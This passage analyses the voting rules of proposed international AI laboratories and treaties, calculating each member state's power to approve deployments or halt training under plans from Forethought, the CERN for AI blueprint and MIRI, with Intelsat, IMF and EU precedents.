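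Changing the two thresholds may have little effect on the power of mid-sized states. The Netherlands and Romania, with about 4 percent of the population each, have nearly the same power whatever the thresholds are. Spain's power peaks at a population threshold of around 70 to 75 percent, much as the second-largest member's does in the simulations with random weights.

A Franco-German working group proposed in 2023 to set both thresholds at 60 percent. Petróczy and Csató find that this would strongly favour small states, because the number of states required would rise to 17, and that it would cut the share of winning coalitions to 8.4 percent. Lowering both thresholds together would shift influence between members much less. With thresholds of 61 percent of the population and 14 states, 20.8 percent of coalitions would win, and no state would lose more than 2 percent of its present power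 on the Shapley–Shubik index, which the study uses throughout. With 57 percent and 13 states, 30.1 percent of coalitions would win, and the largest loss, Germany's, would be 3.2 percent. Lowering both thresholds can therefore make a body considerably more able to act without redistributing much influence among its members.

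## Measuring the voting rules in published proposals

Of the published plans for a joint AI laboratory, Forethought's proposal for a US-led project comes closest to giving voting rules specific enough to measure. It names the founding members and gives shares and thresholds, though Forethought calls it a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. Neither Forethought nor the other sources discussed here publish power indices, so all the coalition counts and indices below are original calculations from the published rules.

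### Who holds the votes

The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes follow equity, which Forethought divides into 100 points:

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15 | Yes |
| Reserve for countries in good standing | 10 | Unclear |
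| For sale to non-founding members | 23 | Only if a country buys it |

Half of the reserve goes to countries in equal shares and half in proportion to population. Any country that agrees not to train its own frontier models can receive a share, even if it does not join. These countries would vote if every point of equity carried a vote, but it seems more likely that the reserve carries no votes. The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix lists influence over decisions only among the benefits for members, and the board of governors is limited to countries with more than 1 percent of the investment.

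Forethought does not divide the 15 points among the eight smaller founders. An equal split would give each 1.875. If they invested in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have well under one point. It would still count as a founder but would miss the 1 percent needed for a board seat.

### Deployment

Deployment is a major decision, which requires two thirds of the votes. The United States holds 52 points, which is two thirds of 78, so it can meet this condition alone as long as no more than 78 points carry votes. The founders hold 67 points in total, so the United States keeps this ability until non-founding countries have more than 11 voting points between them.

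| Equity that carries votes | Total points | US share of votes | Can the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders and the reserve | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders and all 23 points for sale | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| All equity | 100 | 52% | No |

The draft treaty's only condition for a major decision is two thirds of the votes. While the founders are the only voters, the United States could deploy a model even if the other eight founders all objected. It could also amend the treaty alone, because amendments are major decisions. The other condition, the agreement of six of the nine founders, appears only in Forethought's summary of the proposal.

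With both conditions and only the founders voting, a winning coalition consists of the United States and at least five of the other eight. The number of such coalitions is 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93, out of 512. Another founder is decisive when the United States and exactly four of the remaining seven are in favour, which can happen in 35 ways. Coleman's indices are then:

- United States: power to prevent = 93/93 = 1, power to initiate = 93/419 = 0.222
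- each other founder: power to prevent = 35/93 = 0.376, power to initiate = 35/419 = 0.084

These figures do not depend on how the eight smaller founders divide their 15 points, because the United States already meets the condition on votes. The United States has about 28 times as much equity as the average smaller founder, but less than three times as much power over deployments. Any four of the smaller founders can together block a release.

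The missing condition matters just as much to countries that buy equity later. Forethought encourages China to join as a non-founding member. Suppose one such country buys all 23 points, the reserve carries no votes, and the eight smaller founders have equal shares. There are then 90 voting points, and a deployment needs 60. Each cell of the next table lists the power to prevent, then the power to initiate.

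| Conditions and voters | United States | Each other founder | Buyer of 23 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only, founders voting | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | – |
| Votes and founders, founders voting | 1 / 0.222 | 0.376 / 0.084 | – |
| Votes only, founders and buyer voting | 1 / 0.517 | 0.100 / 0.052 | 0.467 / 0.241 |
| Votes and founders, founders and buyer voting | 1 / 0.222 | 0.376 / 0.084 | 0 / 0 |

The buyer would be the second most powerful member under the draft treaty's rule but powerless under the summary's rule, despite having more than a quarter of the votes. The United States and any five other founders have 61.375 points together, so any coalition that includes the United States and satisfies the founders' condition already has the 60 votes it needs. Splitting the 23 points among several countries would not help them.

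This result depends on the equal split. If the five smallest founders together had fewer than eight points, some coalitions would need the buyer's votes, so a country considering the purchase would need to see each founder's share as well as the final wording of the rule. However the founders' shares were split, the buyer would have no power over ordinary decisions, because the United States has a majority by itself.

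### Halting

The draft treaty lists nine kinds of major decision, including the choice of company to develop the models and disputes over membership, but it does not list halting. The list may be incomplete, because Forethought introduces it with the word "include". One listed item, enforcement of the project's agreements, might also cover an order to stop a training run that breaks them.

If a halt is an ordinary decision, the United States can decide it alone with its majority, however many of the 100 points carry votes. Its power to initiate a halt and its power to prevent one are then both 1, and the other members have no power. If a halt counts as enforcement, it needs the same majorities as a deployment. The other founders then gain some power, but the United States can still block any halt.

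The kill switches could change this completely, depending on whether each founder can use them alone or all nine must act together. The next table compares these two readings with two hypothetical rules, assuming only the founders take part. One rule lets any three founders halt the work, and the other lets any group that could have blocked a deployment halt it.

| Who can halt | US: initiate | US: prevent | Other founder: initiate | Other founder: prevent |
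|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of votes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The US and at least five others | 0.222 | 1 | 0.084 | 0.376 |
| Any one founder | 1 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 |
| All nine founders together | 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Any three founders (hypothetical) | 0.609 | 0.060 | 0.609 | 0.060 |
| The US alone, or any four others (hypothetical) | 1 | 0.222 | 0.376 | 0.084 |

A smaller founder's power to initiate a halt thus ranges from 0 to 1 in Forethought's publications. The reading in which one founder can halt the project alone fits the switches' purpose best, since they are meant to guard against the United States taking over the data centres. Its weakness is that New Zealand could stop a project in which it had invested less than 2 percent.

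Letting any three founders order a halt guards better against false alarms. Of the 512 coalitions, 46 have fewer than three members and cannot order a halt, while the other 466 can. Each founder has 28 swings, so its power to initiate is 28/46, or 0.609, and its power to prevent is 28/466, or 0.060. The United States would have no more power over halts than any other founder, which it may not accept. The rule would also allow contradictory decisions, because six founders, including the United States, could deploy a model while the other three halted it. Requiring four founders would remove that conflict and reduce each founder's power to initiate a halt to 0.431.

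A founder able to switch off the data centres might not keep them off for long, because Forethought does not specify who may restart them. If restarting is an ordinary decision, the United States can order it at once. But half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States, where the host governments could presumably cut the power whatever the voting rules were.

A second technical safeguard in the proposal is also a voting rule. If it proves feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt the weights. Founders count equally under this rule, so the United States has no veto. Each of the nine scores 0.431 for the power to prevent decryption and 0.147 for the power to initiate it.

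In practice, this would restore the founders' condition that the draft treaty leaves out, because the United States could win a deployment vote alone and still be unable to decrypt the model. Any four founders could also halt a running model by refusing approval if it had to be renewed every month, for example, but they would lose that power if they approved once and the weights stayed decrypted. The draft treaty includes neither the encryption nor the kill switches.

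The project might also halt without a vote. The draft treaty requires a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties further development to safety measures as models become more capable. Such a policy could require work to stop when a model reaches a given level of capability. Members would then exercise their power mainly when writing the policy, which requires a supermajority of the votes. If that means two thirds and only the founders vote, the United States could write the policy alone. If other countries hold enough votes to prevent this, the United States could still block any policy with a halt it disliked. If deciding whether a model had reached the level that triggers a halt were an ordinary decision, the United States would control that too.

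### Intelsat's rules

Forethought based its proposal largely on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) describes Intelsat's voting rules under the interim agreements of 1964. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which organisers estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes. New members could receive at most 17 percent in total, and the founders' shares fell in proportion to make room for them.

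MacAskill and Hadshar report that this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 percent, but cutting the reported starting share of 60.1 percent by 17 percent gives 49.9 percent. A starting share of 61 percent would give 50.6 percent, so the reported share may be slightly too low. This small difference determines whether the United States could have lost its majority.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. For some of them, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The change was aimed at the European members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the United States needed some European support before the deadline but could win without it afterwards.

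The effect is easy to measure if the Europeans vote as one bloc and Canada, Australia and Japan as another. Before the deadline, the United States and Europe each have a veto, with a power to initiate of 0.333, and the other bloc is powerless. After it, the United States needs either bloc, as X needed either Y or Z in the three-member laboratory:

| Bloc | Before 60 days: prevent / initiate | After 60 days: prevent / initiate |
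|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 / 0.333 | 1 / 0.6 |
| Europe | 1 / 0.333 | 0.333 / 0.2 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 0 / 0 | 0.333 / 0.2 |

The Europeans did not have to vote together, and MacAskill and Hadshar note that Intelsat took most decisions unanimously. The table therefore shows what each side could threaten in negotiations, not how the votes went.

Intelsat's closest equivalent to a deployment was a satellite launch, and its rules made launches easier to approve after two months of disagreement. This helped Intelsat, which wanted to put satellites into orbit quickly. In an AI laboratory, the same rule would weaken the members that object to a release just when a disagreement has proved hard to settle.

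Intelsat's formula has one advantage over Forethought's. It required a fixed percentage on top of the American votes, so the United States could never take an important decision alone, whoever else was voting. For Forethought's founders, the 12.5 percent would be 8.375 of the 67 points. If the smaller founders hold equal shares, four of them fall short of that and five exceed it. The winning coalitions would be the same 93 as under the summary's two conditions, but the rule would not need a separate count of founders.

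The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports that the new Board of Governors could decide matters of substance with either two thirds of the votes or the support of all but three members, regardless of voting shares. The United States could block a two-thirds majority by itself but needed three other members to block the second route, so on this account it no longer had a veto. Forethought describes the overview as rough and partly based on conversations with language models, so anyone drafting a similar rule should check it against the agreements.

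The United States had accepted from the start that it would have to renegotiate. Forethought's draft treaty contains a similar promise, with definitive arrangements due by 2045 or within five years of the development of artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. The powers calculated above would therefore apply while the project builds its most consequential systems, and could change afterwards.

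### The CERN for AI blueprint

European proposals for a joint AI laboratory are often named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI*, a detailed plan from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), would give each member state one political representative on the laboratory's board. Votes "could be partly weighted by each country's investment", and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority.

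Nobody can calculate indices from this, because CFG gives neither the weights nor the threshold. The word "partly" alone could describe many different sets of weights. Suppose the five-member laboratory distributed half of its 100 votes equally and half by investment. The weights would change from 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 to 30, 22.5, 17.5, 16 and 14. With the deployment threshold still at 75, A would keep its veto, but B, C, D and E would all have a power to prevent of 0.6, up from 0.143 for E and down from 0.714 for B.

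CFG also suggests that strategic decisions, such as changes to operations or to the policy on new members, could require a supermajority of all full members and a separate supermajority of the founders. It leaves the exact threshold for the founders to negotiate. As in Forethought's plan, requiring the founders' approval might make the votes of later members irrelevant, depending on the numbers.

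The board would approve significant decisions about scaling up and distributing models, based on proposals from a separate board of independent experts. If the members can vote only after the experts make a proposal, a state could initiate deployment only of models that the experts put forward. CFG also mentions a tie-breaking seat for the European Commission. This could matter under a simple majority, but it would have little effect under a supermajority, where a tied motion fails anyway.

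CFG does not propose a halt vote. The board would not control day-to-day operations, and the executive director would have the final say within the management team. The director might therefore decide whether to stop a training run, in which case the members' power over that decision would come mainly from their power to replace the director. The blueprint also provides for a safety framework and predefined triggers that would change how the institution governs itself, and either could include a halt. Measuring the power to halt would require the text of these rules and the threshold for adopting them.

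### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that would ban the largest training runs and place medium-sized ones under supervision. The treaty would not create a laboratory, but its rules for starting and pausing work are precise enough to compare.

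An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A supervised training run could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors had both approved it in writing. If the two countries are treated as the only voters, only one of the four possible coalitions wins, the one containing both. Each country's power to prevent the run is then 1, and its power to initiate it is 1/3.

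A technical body under the Council could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour, and the pause would last until the body considered the run safe. However, each Council member could veto the body's decisions, and the draft makes no exception for pauses. A pause order therefore stands only if neither country vetoes it. Each country's power to prevent the pause is 1, and its power to initiate it is 1/3.

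Either country could thus stop the other's training run before it began but could not be sure of stopping it afterwards. C and D have the same problem in the five-member laboratory, where they can block a release but cannot order a halt. A pause rule that gave each country the same power as the approval rule would let either one stop a run already under way.

Adding members to the Council would make pauses even harder to initiate if every new member also received a veto. With five members, each member's power to initiate a pause would be only 1/31. Scher and colleagues expect the Council may admit other powerful states, but they note that the agreement is most flexible when few parties have to approve a change.

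Under the draft's separate emergency rule, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the limits on training if waiting would create a security risk. The new limits would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them. One official could therefore impose a restriction, but keeping it beyond 30 days would require both countries to agree. The draft does not make clear whether either country could use its general veto during the 30 days. If so, the emergency power would be no stronger than an ordinary pause order.

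Another version of the draft, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives the supervising agency 30 days to respond to a report of a planned training run. If the agency neither responds nor gives notice that it needs more time, the run is approved. A deadlocked or understaffed agency would therefore let training begin, whereas the two inspectors' rule would require both signatures first. This version also lets two thirds of the Executive Council authorise exceptions to the training limits. With two members, both would still have to agree, but with three or more, no single state could block an exception.

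## Setting thresholds and weights to reach a chosen balance

Most published plans start from shares and thresholds, and readers then have to work out who can block what. Drafters can instead decide first which groups of members should be able to start or block each decision, and then look for a rule that fits.

### From groups to a threshold

The procedure has five steps:

1. For each decision, state which groups must be able to pass it and which must be able to block it.
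2. Turn each blocking requirement into a group that must fail. If C and D must be able to block a deployment, then A, B and E must not be able to pass one.
3. Keep only the smallest groups that must pass and the largest groups that must fail. The rest follow, because an extra member never makes a winning group lose.
4. Set the threshold above the votes of the heaviest group that must fail, but no higher than the votes of the lightest group that must pass.
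5. Calculate Coleman's indices and the power to act, and check whether a deployment and a halt of the same model could both pass.

Suppose the laboratory's five members, A to E, have 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 votes respectively and agree on four requirements for deployment. A must have a veto. C and D must be able to block together. A and B must be able to deploy with either C or D. A must also be able to deploy without B if C, D and E all agree.

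| Group | Votes | Must pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80 | Pass |
| A, B, D | 77 | Pass |
| A, C, D, E | 75 | Pass |
| A, B, E | 73 | Fail, so that C and D can block |
| B, C, D, E | 60 | Fail, so that A has a veto |

The threshold must be above 73 and no higher than 75. At either 74 or 75, E's power to prevent a deployment is only 0.143. If the members find that too low, they have to revise the list of groups, because 74 and 75 produce the same winning coalitions.

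### A halt rule that no threshold can produce

Suppose the members want C, D and E together to be able to halt the work, in case the two largest investors ignore a danger. They also want to prevent A from halting it alone. A could otherwise threaten a halt to win concessions on other matters, or to help its own companies if they compete with the laboratory.

If C, D and E, with 35 votes together, must be able to pass a proposal and A, with 40, must not be able to pass it alone, no threshold works, because it would have to be at most 35 and also above 40. The same problem arises whenever a group that must fail has at least as many votes as a group that must pass. The members can then change the weights, count members instead of votes, or require both a minimum number of votes and a minimum number of members.

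The table compares these remedies with the present threshold. Each cell gives the power to initiate a halt, then the power to prevent one.

| Halt rule | Winning coalitions (of 32) | A | B | C, D and E, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 votes (present rule) | 24 | 1 / 0.333 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.083 |
| Separate weights of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, with a threshold of 3 | 20 | 0.833 / 0.5 | 0.333 / 0.2 | 0.333 / 0.2 |
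| Any two members | 26 | 0.667 / 0.154 | 0.667 / 0.154 | 0.667 / 0.154 |
| Any three members | 16 | 0.375 / 0.375 | 0.375 / 0.375 | 0.375 / 0.375 |
| 30 votes and at least two members | 23 | 0.778 / 0.304 | 0.778 / 0.304 | 0.333 / 0.130 |

### Separate weights for halts

With separate weights, investment still determines votes on deployment, but votes on halts use a different scale. In the table's example, A needs one partner to stop the work, and any three of the others can stop it without A. C, D and E gain on both indices. B loses most, because its investment no longer gives it more say than E has.

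A loses the ability to halt alone, but its power to keep the work going rises from 0.333 to 0.5. A might still refuse, because accepting that its money buys fewer votes on one decision will make it harder to resist the same demand on others. Drafters can avoid a second voting scale by writing the same rule as a halt that passes with 41 votes or with any three members.

A less abrupt change is to distribute some of the halt votes equally, as the IMF does in all its decisions. According to Leech, each IMF member received 250 basic votes plus one vote for every 100,000 dollars of its financial quota. In the laboratory, C, D and E together outweigh A if more than one ninth of the votes are distributed equally. At 12 percent, for example, A has 37.6 votes and C, D and E have 38 in total.

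The IMF's experience shows how such a provision can weaken over time. Basic votes made up over 14 percent of the total in 1956, which would have been enough in the laboratory. But each member's basic votes stayed at 250 while the quotas grew, and by 1999 their share had fallen to 2.1 percent, according to Leech. Forethought puts the current share at about 5 percent. A charter should therefore fix the equal part as a percentage of all votes, so that later investment does not shrink it.

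### One vote per member

If any two members can halt the work, 26 of the 32 coalitions win. A member has a swing when exactly one of the other four favours halting, which can happen in four ways. Its power to initiate a halt is therefore 4/6, or 0.667, and its power to prevent one is 4/26, or 0.154.

C, D and E gain most from this rule. A and B lose on both indices, A more than B. A's strongest objection would be that D and E, with a fifth of the investment between them, could stop a project to which A had contributed twice as much as they had together. They could also halt a model that A, B and C had just voted to deploy. Requiring three members for a halt removes that conflict and still meets both original demands, but it cuts everyone's power to initiate a halt to 0.375.

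A would also have to worry about enlargement, because every new member would get a full vote however little it paid. With nine members and the any-two rule, each member's power to initiate would be 0.8 and its power to prevent only 0.016.

Large contributors have resisted equal votes before. Forethought's overview reports that the United States wanted weighted voting in the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, and declined to join when it did not get it. Other objections to the treaty may also have mattered, but a laboratory that depends on one state's money and chips has good reason to take the precedent seriously.

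### A double requirement of votes and members

The third remedy keeps the 30 votes and also requires at least two members in favour. This changes only A on its own from a winning coalition to a losing one. A then needs a partner, though even E is enough.

C, D and E gain a little power because A sometimes needs them. B also gains a little and becomes as powerful as A, since each can now halt the work with any one other member. A may resent this equality after investing 60 percent more than B. It may also object on safety grounds, because the work continues if only A sees a danger or only A is willing to act on it.

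Double requirements are common in existing institutions. According to Forethought, amendments at the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries, need three fifths of the members with four fifths of the votes. To block a proposal in the EU Council on the basis of population, states must have more than 35 percent of the population and number at least four, so the three largest cannot veto a proposal on their own. Petróczy cites a proposal to require a majority of members as well as a majority of votes at the IMF.

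In a very small laboratory, a double requirement can often be replaced by a single weighted vote. The rule of 30 votes and two members has the same winning coalitions as a vote in which A and B have two votes each, the others have one, and a halt needs three. Kurz and Napel (2012), in *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem for small voting bodies*, give counts that explain why. With up to five members, weights can reproduce every rule that ranks the members consistently, meaning that replacing a lower-ranked member with a higher-ranked one never makes a winning coalition lose. With six members, 60 of the 1,171 such rules have no equivalent weights.

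Other double requirements have no equivalent weights even with four members. Suppose a halt needs at least one of two European members, France and Germany, and at least one of two Asian members, Japan and South Korea. France and Japan can halt, and so can Germany and South Korea, so the four weights must total at least twice the threshold. But France and Germany cannot halt, and neither can Japan and South Korea, so the same total must be less than twice the threshold, which is impossible. Drafters who want regional balance therefore have to write the two requirements separately.

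Of the three remedies, requiring both enough votes and enough members seems the easiest to negotiate, because it removes the one power the members objected to and changes little else. Drafters who care most about C, D and E would do better with a count of members, if they can persuade A to accept it.

### Finding weights for a target distribution of power

Members may also start from the shares of power they want, such as shares that match their investments. Leech proposes a method that reaches such a target by repeated correction. It starts with a first guess at the weights, calculates every member's Banzhaf share, and then adjusts each weight:

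new weight = old weight + λ × (target share − current share)

Here λ is a positive number that sets the size of each correction. A member with too much power loses votes, and a member with too little gains them. The calculation repeats with the new weights until the remaining differences are negligible. Leech stopped when the sum of their squares fell below 10^−15.

For the IMF in 1999, he used each member's share of the votes as its target share of power. At the 50 percent threshold, where the American share of power was 25.4 percent, a first correction with λ at 0.5 would reduce the American weight from 17.55 to about 13.6 percent. The final results were:

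| Member | Target share of power (%) | Votes needed at a 50% threshold (%) | Votes needed at an 85% threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.55 | 14.06 | 69.78 |
| Japan | 6.30 | 6.53 | 2.20 |
| Italy | 3.34 | 3.48 | 1.23 |

The American figure for the 85 percent threshold is so high because a high threshold makes members nearly equal, and the United States can regain a clear lead in power only if the others matter less. With 69.78 percent of the votes, it needs another 15.22 percent to pass a motion, which is almost exactly half of what everyone else holds.

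One set of weights therefore rarely suits two thresholds. A pair of dual votes is an important exception for a joint laboratory, because every member has the same Banzhaf share in both. If deployments needed 85 percent of the votes and halts needed just over 15 percent, the weights in the last column would produce the target shares for both decisions. The laboratory would still need different weights for budgets and other matters it decided by simple majority.

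The target also doesn't specify whether a state has a veto. A share of 17.55 percent comes with a veto at the 85 percent threshold but not at the 50 percent threshold. Drafters who use Leech's method should therefore first choose the threshold, based on the vetoes and the power to act that it produces, and then look for weights.

Petróczy suggests changing the threshold rather than the weights, since weights usually depend on contributions or agreements that are hard to reopen. With a 58 percent threshold in today's IMF, the United States would have 16.93 percent of the power with 16.49 percent of the votes, and the Board's power to act would be 0.26. This would match power to contributions but lose the 85 percent rule's protection against disputed decisions, so it suits a laboratory's budget better than its deployments.

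### Why small laboratories have few choices

Leech's method worked well for 178 members, but it can fail completely for three. In the three-member laboratory, X, Y and Z have 45, 30 and 25 votes, and the threshold is 70. Suppose they want shares of power equal to these vote shares. With λ at 0.5, the first correction changes the votes to 37.5, 35 and 27.5, which makes Z powerless. The second changes them to 35, 25 and 40, which makes Y powerless and gives Z, the smallest investor, the most votes.

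No further correction can help, because the target is out of reach. Three members have only eight different voting rules, apart from swapping the members' names, and these produce just four distributions of Banzhaf shares. Boratyn and colleagues list them:

- one member has all the power
- two members have half each
- one member has three fifths and the others have one fifth each
- all three have one third

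The closest to 45, 30 and 25 percent is one third each, which misses the target by about 23 percentage points in total.

The choice of balances is limited because power depends only on which coalitions can win. Different weights and thresholds often produce the same winning coalitions, and a small body has few possible sets of them. Kurz and Napel count 117 weighted rules for five members, or 208 including rules that no weights can reproduce. For seven members, the number of weighted rules rises to 29,373.

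They also measured how closely the best weighted rule can match a target. With five members, the total error across all members was at least 10 percentage points for half of the targets they tried. With nine members, as among Forethought's founders, this figure was about 1.5 points, and with 15 it was about 0.1. The figures for nine and 15 come from random samples of targets and a search that may have missed the best rule, so the true errors could be slightly smaller.

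Adding members does not always make it possible to match a chosen division of power. Kurz (2014), in *The Inverse Problem for Power Distributions in Committees*, considers a target in which one member has 75 percent of the power, a second has 25 percent and everyone else has none. However many members there are, every rule misses this target by at least 12.5 percentage points in total. Two dominant investors who pay three quarters and one quarter of the costs therefore could not divide power in the same proportions.

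Shortcuts designed for large bodies can also mislead small ones. One formula, by the mathematician Wojciech Słomczyński and the physicist Karol Życzkowski, uses the target shares as weights and sets the threshold at:

½ × (1 + √(sum of the squared weights))

For the IMF it gives 60.9 percent, close to Petróczy's 58 or 59 percent. For the five-member laboratory it gives 75.8 percent, which rounds up to 76 votes. At that threshold, E has no power, and the members' shares of power differ from their shares of the votes by a total of 26 percentage points. The total difference is 12 points at 75 votes and 10 points at 67.

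Kurz and Napel warn that methods like Leech's can also stop at a rule that is better than its neighbours but not the best available. Their exact method avoids this by proving that no other rule comes closer to the chosen balance, but its computing time grows from less than a second for six members to several days for twelve. A laboratory with up to seven members can check every weighted rule.

### What the power to act says about deployments and halts

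In the five-member laboratory, the power to act is 7/32 (0.219) for a deployment and 24/32 (0.75) for a halt. The two figures sum to slightly less than 1 because the two voting rules are not quite duals.

These figures compare how demanding the two rules are. If every member voted by tossing a coin, about one in five deployment motions and three in four halt motions would pass. The laboratory would not necessarily halt more often than it deployed, because members do not vote at random and would probably call for a halt only in unusual circumstances.

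Suppose instead that each member independently supports a deployment with 90 percent probability and a halt with 10 percent. Under the same rules as before, deployment motions then pass about 87 percent of the time and halt motions about 13 percent, which reverses their earlier order.

How often members vote also matters. If they held a halt vote every month and formed their views anew each time, at least one halt would pass in about 80 percent of years. A deployment motion that failed in March could return in April, so a low power to act may only delay a release unless the charter limits repeat votes.

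A halt rule with a higher power to act does not always produce more halts. The power to act is 0.81 if any two members can halt and 0.75 if 30 votes are needed. But if each member has only a 10 percent chance of supporting a halt, the any-two rule produces a halt in about 8 percent of votes and the 30-vote rule in about 13 percent, mainly because A can halt alone under the 30-vote rule. Drafters who expect support for halts to be rare should repeat the calculation with low probabilities of support before they choose a rule.

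## Testing the result against blocs, abstention and shared evidence

Coleman's indices assume that members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no. Leech argues that this reflects members' rights and is "not a behavioural assumption". On that reading, the indices measure a priori power, which comes from the rules alone. An analyst who uses more realistic probabilities measures actual power.

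A state deciding whether to join a laboratory needs to know how far its power to block can differ from its power to initiate. Some of its partners will be allies, some will abstain from awkward votes, and all of them will probably read the same safety test results.

### Members that vote as a bloc

Suppose C, D and E agree to always vote together. Their bloc has 35 votes, while A has 40 and B has 25. A and the bloc together have exactly the 75 votes needed for a deployment. A and B have only 65, and B and the bloc only 60, so a deployment passes only if A and the bloc both support it, whatever B does. Either A or the bloc can pass a halt alone, but B's 25 votes are not enough. B, the second-largest investor, now has no power in either vote.

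What C, D and E gain depends on how they settle their common position. In a 1973 article that Leech recounts, Coleman compared a member's power outside a bloc with its power inside. The power inside is the member's power over the bloc's decisions multiplied by the bloc's power over the whole body. A member gains power by joining if this product is larger than its power outside.

If the three decide by majority, each is decisive inside the bloc when the other two disagree, which has a probability of 1/2. The bloc is decisive over a deployment when A votes yes and over a halt when A votes no, which is also 1/2. Each of the three therefore has a Banzhaf measure of 1/4 in both votes. Without the bloc, the figures for deployments were 3/16 for C and D and 1/16 for E, and each had 1/8 for halts. Coleman's indices change as follows:

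| Power | A | B | C and D, each | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a deployment | 1 → 1 | 0.714 → 0 | 0.429 → 0.5 | 0.143 → 0.5 |
| Initiate a deployment | 0.28 → 0.333 | 0.20 → 0 | 0.12 → 0.167 | 0.04 → 0.167 |
| Initiate a halt | 1 → 1 | 0.75 → 0 | 0.25 → 0.5 | 0.25 → 0.5 |
| Prevent a halt | 0.333 → 0.333 | 0.25 → 0 | 0.083 → 0.167 | 0.083 → 0.167 |

E gains most from the bloc, but it no longer controls its own votes. If A, C and D want to deploy a model and B and E do not, E can stop them without the bloc, because they have only 67 votes. Inside the bloc, C and D outvote E and cast E's eight votes for the deployment.

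The bloc may also be fragile. Leech and Leech (2004), in *Voting Power and Voting Blocs*, note that a member should compare joining with staying out while the others still vote together. If D and E vote together without C, C has a Banzhaf measure of 1/4 in both votes, the same as it would have inside the bloc. B would also have 1/4 instead of zero, so B has a reason to offer C something to stay out.

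Leech and Leech analyzed a larger case, a legislature of 100 members with one vote each that decides by simple majority. With no blocs, each member is decisive about 8 percent of the time. If some members form one bloc and settle its position by majority, a bloc member's chance of being decisive peaks at 18.8 percent, when the bloc has 13 members. A smaller bloc has less power over the legislature, and a larger one gives each member less say in its position. Members outside the bloc lose much of their power, and they have almost none once the bloc has more than about 20 members.

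If there is a rival bloc with 40 members, the best size for a bloc rises from 13 to 49, and a member's power at that size is only 0.114. When two large blocs are close in size, they largely cancel each other out, and an independent member can have more power than a member of either. Unaligned members might have this advantage in a laboratory with American and European blocs of similar weight.

Coleman found that a coalition inside a body can also raise or lower the body's power to act, depending on how restrictive the coalition's own rules are. Under majority rule inside the bloc, the laboratory's power to act on deployments rises slightly, from 0.219 to 0.25. If C, D and E instead privately agree to oppose any deployment unless all three want it, and to support any halt that one of them wants, that power falls to 0.063. Each of the three can then block a deployment or halt the work alone,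 although the charter still sets the thresholds at 75 and 30. A charter cannot easily forbid such a pact, so drafters who don't want any one member to be able to halt the work should check which alliances could make that possible.

If only founders vote, a deployment under Forethought's plan needs votes from the United States and at least five of the eight other founders. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance. If they voted together for a deployment, they would need only one more vote from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. Each of those four countries' power to prevent a deployment would fall from 0.376 to 0.067, and they could block one only if all four voted against it.

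Real institutions sometimes build blocs into their rules. On the IMF's Executive Board, a director elected by several countries casts all their votes as a unit. Leech reports that in 1999 the Italian director cast 4.27 percent of the votes, although Italy itself had 3.3 percent. Italy had more than half of its group's votes, so its partners could not have outvoted it. Leech did not calculate the members' power in two stages, partly because the groups do not all choose their directors the same way. The Scandinavian group, for example, rotates the post.

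The opposite of a bloc is a pair of members that refuse to support the same motion. Rushdi and Rushdi (2023), in *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Voting Systems*, take three equal members of which any two can pass a motion. If two of them refuse to vote yes together, each drops from two swings to one, while the third member keeps both of its own. In a simplified model of the Scottish Parliament of 2007, the third-largest party became the most powerful when the two largest refused to support the same motion.

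If A and B were such rivals, the only group able to deploy a model would be A, C, D and E, with exactly 75 votes. B would again be powerless over deployments, and E, with eight votes, would have a veto.

### Abstention and absence

The calculations so far have only two options, yes and no. If a member may also abstain, the charter has to specify whether a threshold is a share of all votes or of the votes cast. Suppose A abstains, so that the other members have 60 votes between them:

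| Decision | Threshold | Votes needed | Smallest groups that can pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 30 of all 100 votes | 30 | B with any one other member, or C, D and E together |
| Halt | 30 percent of votes cast | 18 | B alone, or any two of C, D and E |
| Deployment | 75 of all 100 votes | 75 | None |
| Deployment | 75 percent of votes cast | 45 | B with any two of C, D and E |

D and E, with 20 votes, can halt the work if the threshold is a share of votes cast, but not if it is a share of all votes. This choice affects deployments even more. A has a veto, but if only votes cast count, A has to turn up and vote no to use it.

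An example from Vermeule shows why this choice can matter more than the fraction required. In a body of 100 members, 40 vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 abstain. The motion passes if it needs two thirds of the votes cast, but fails if it needs a simple majority of all members. A rule based on votes cast also needs a quorum, a minimum attendance. Without one, E could deploy a model if it were the only member to vote.

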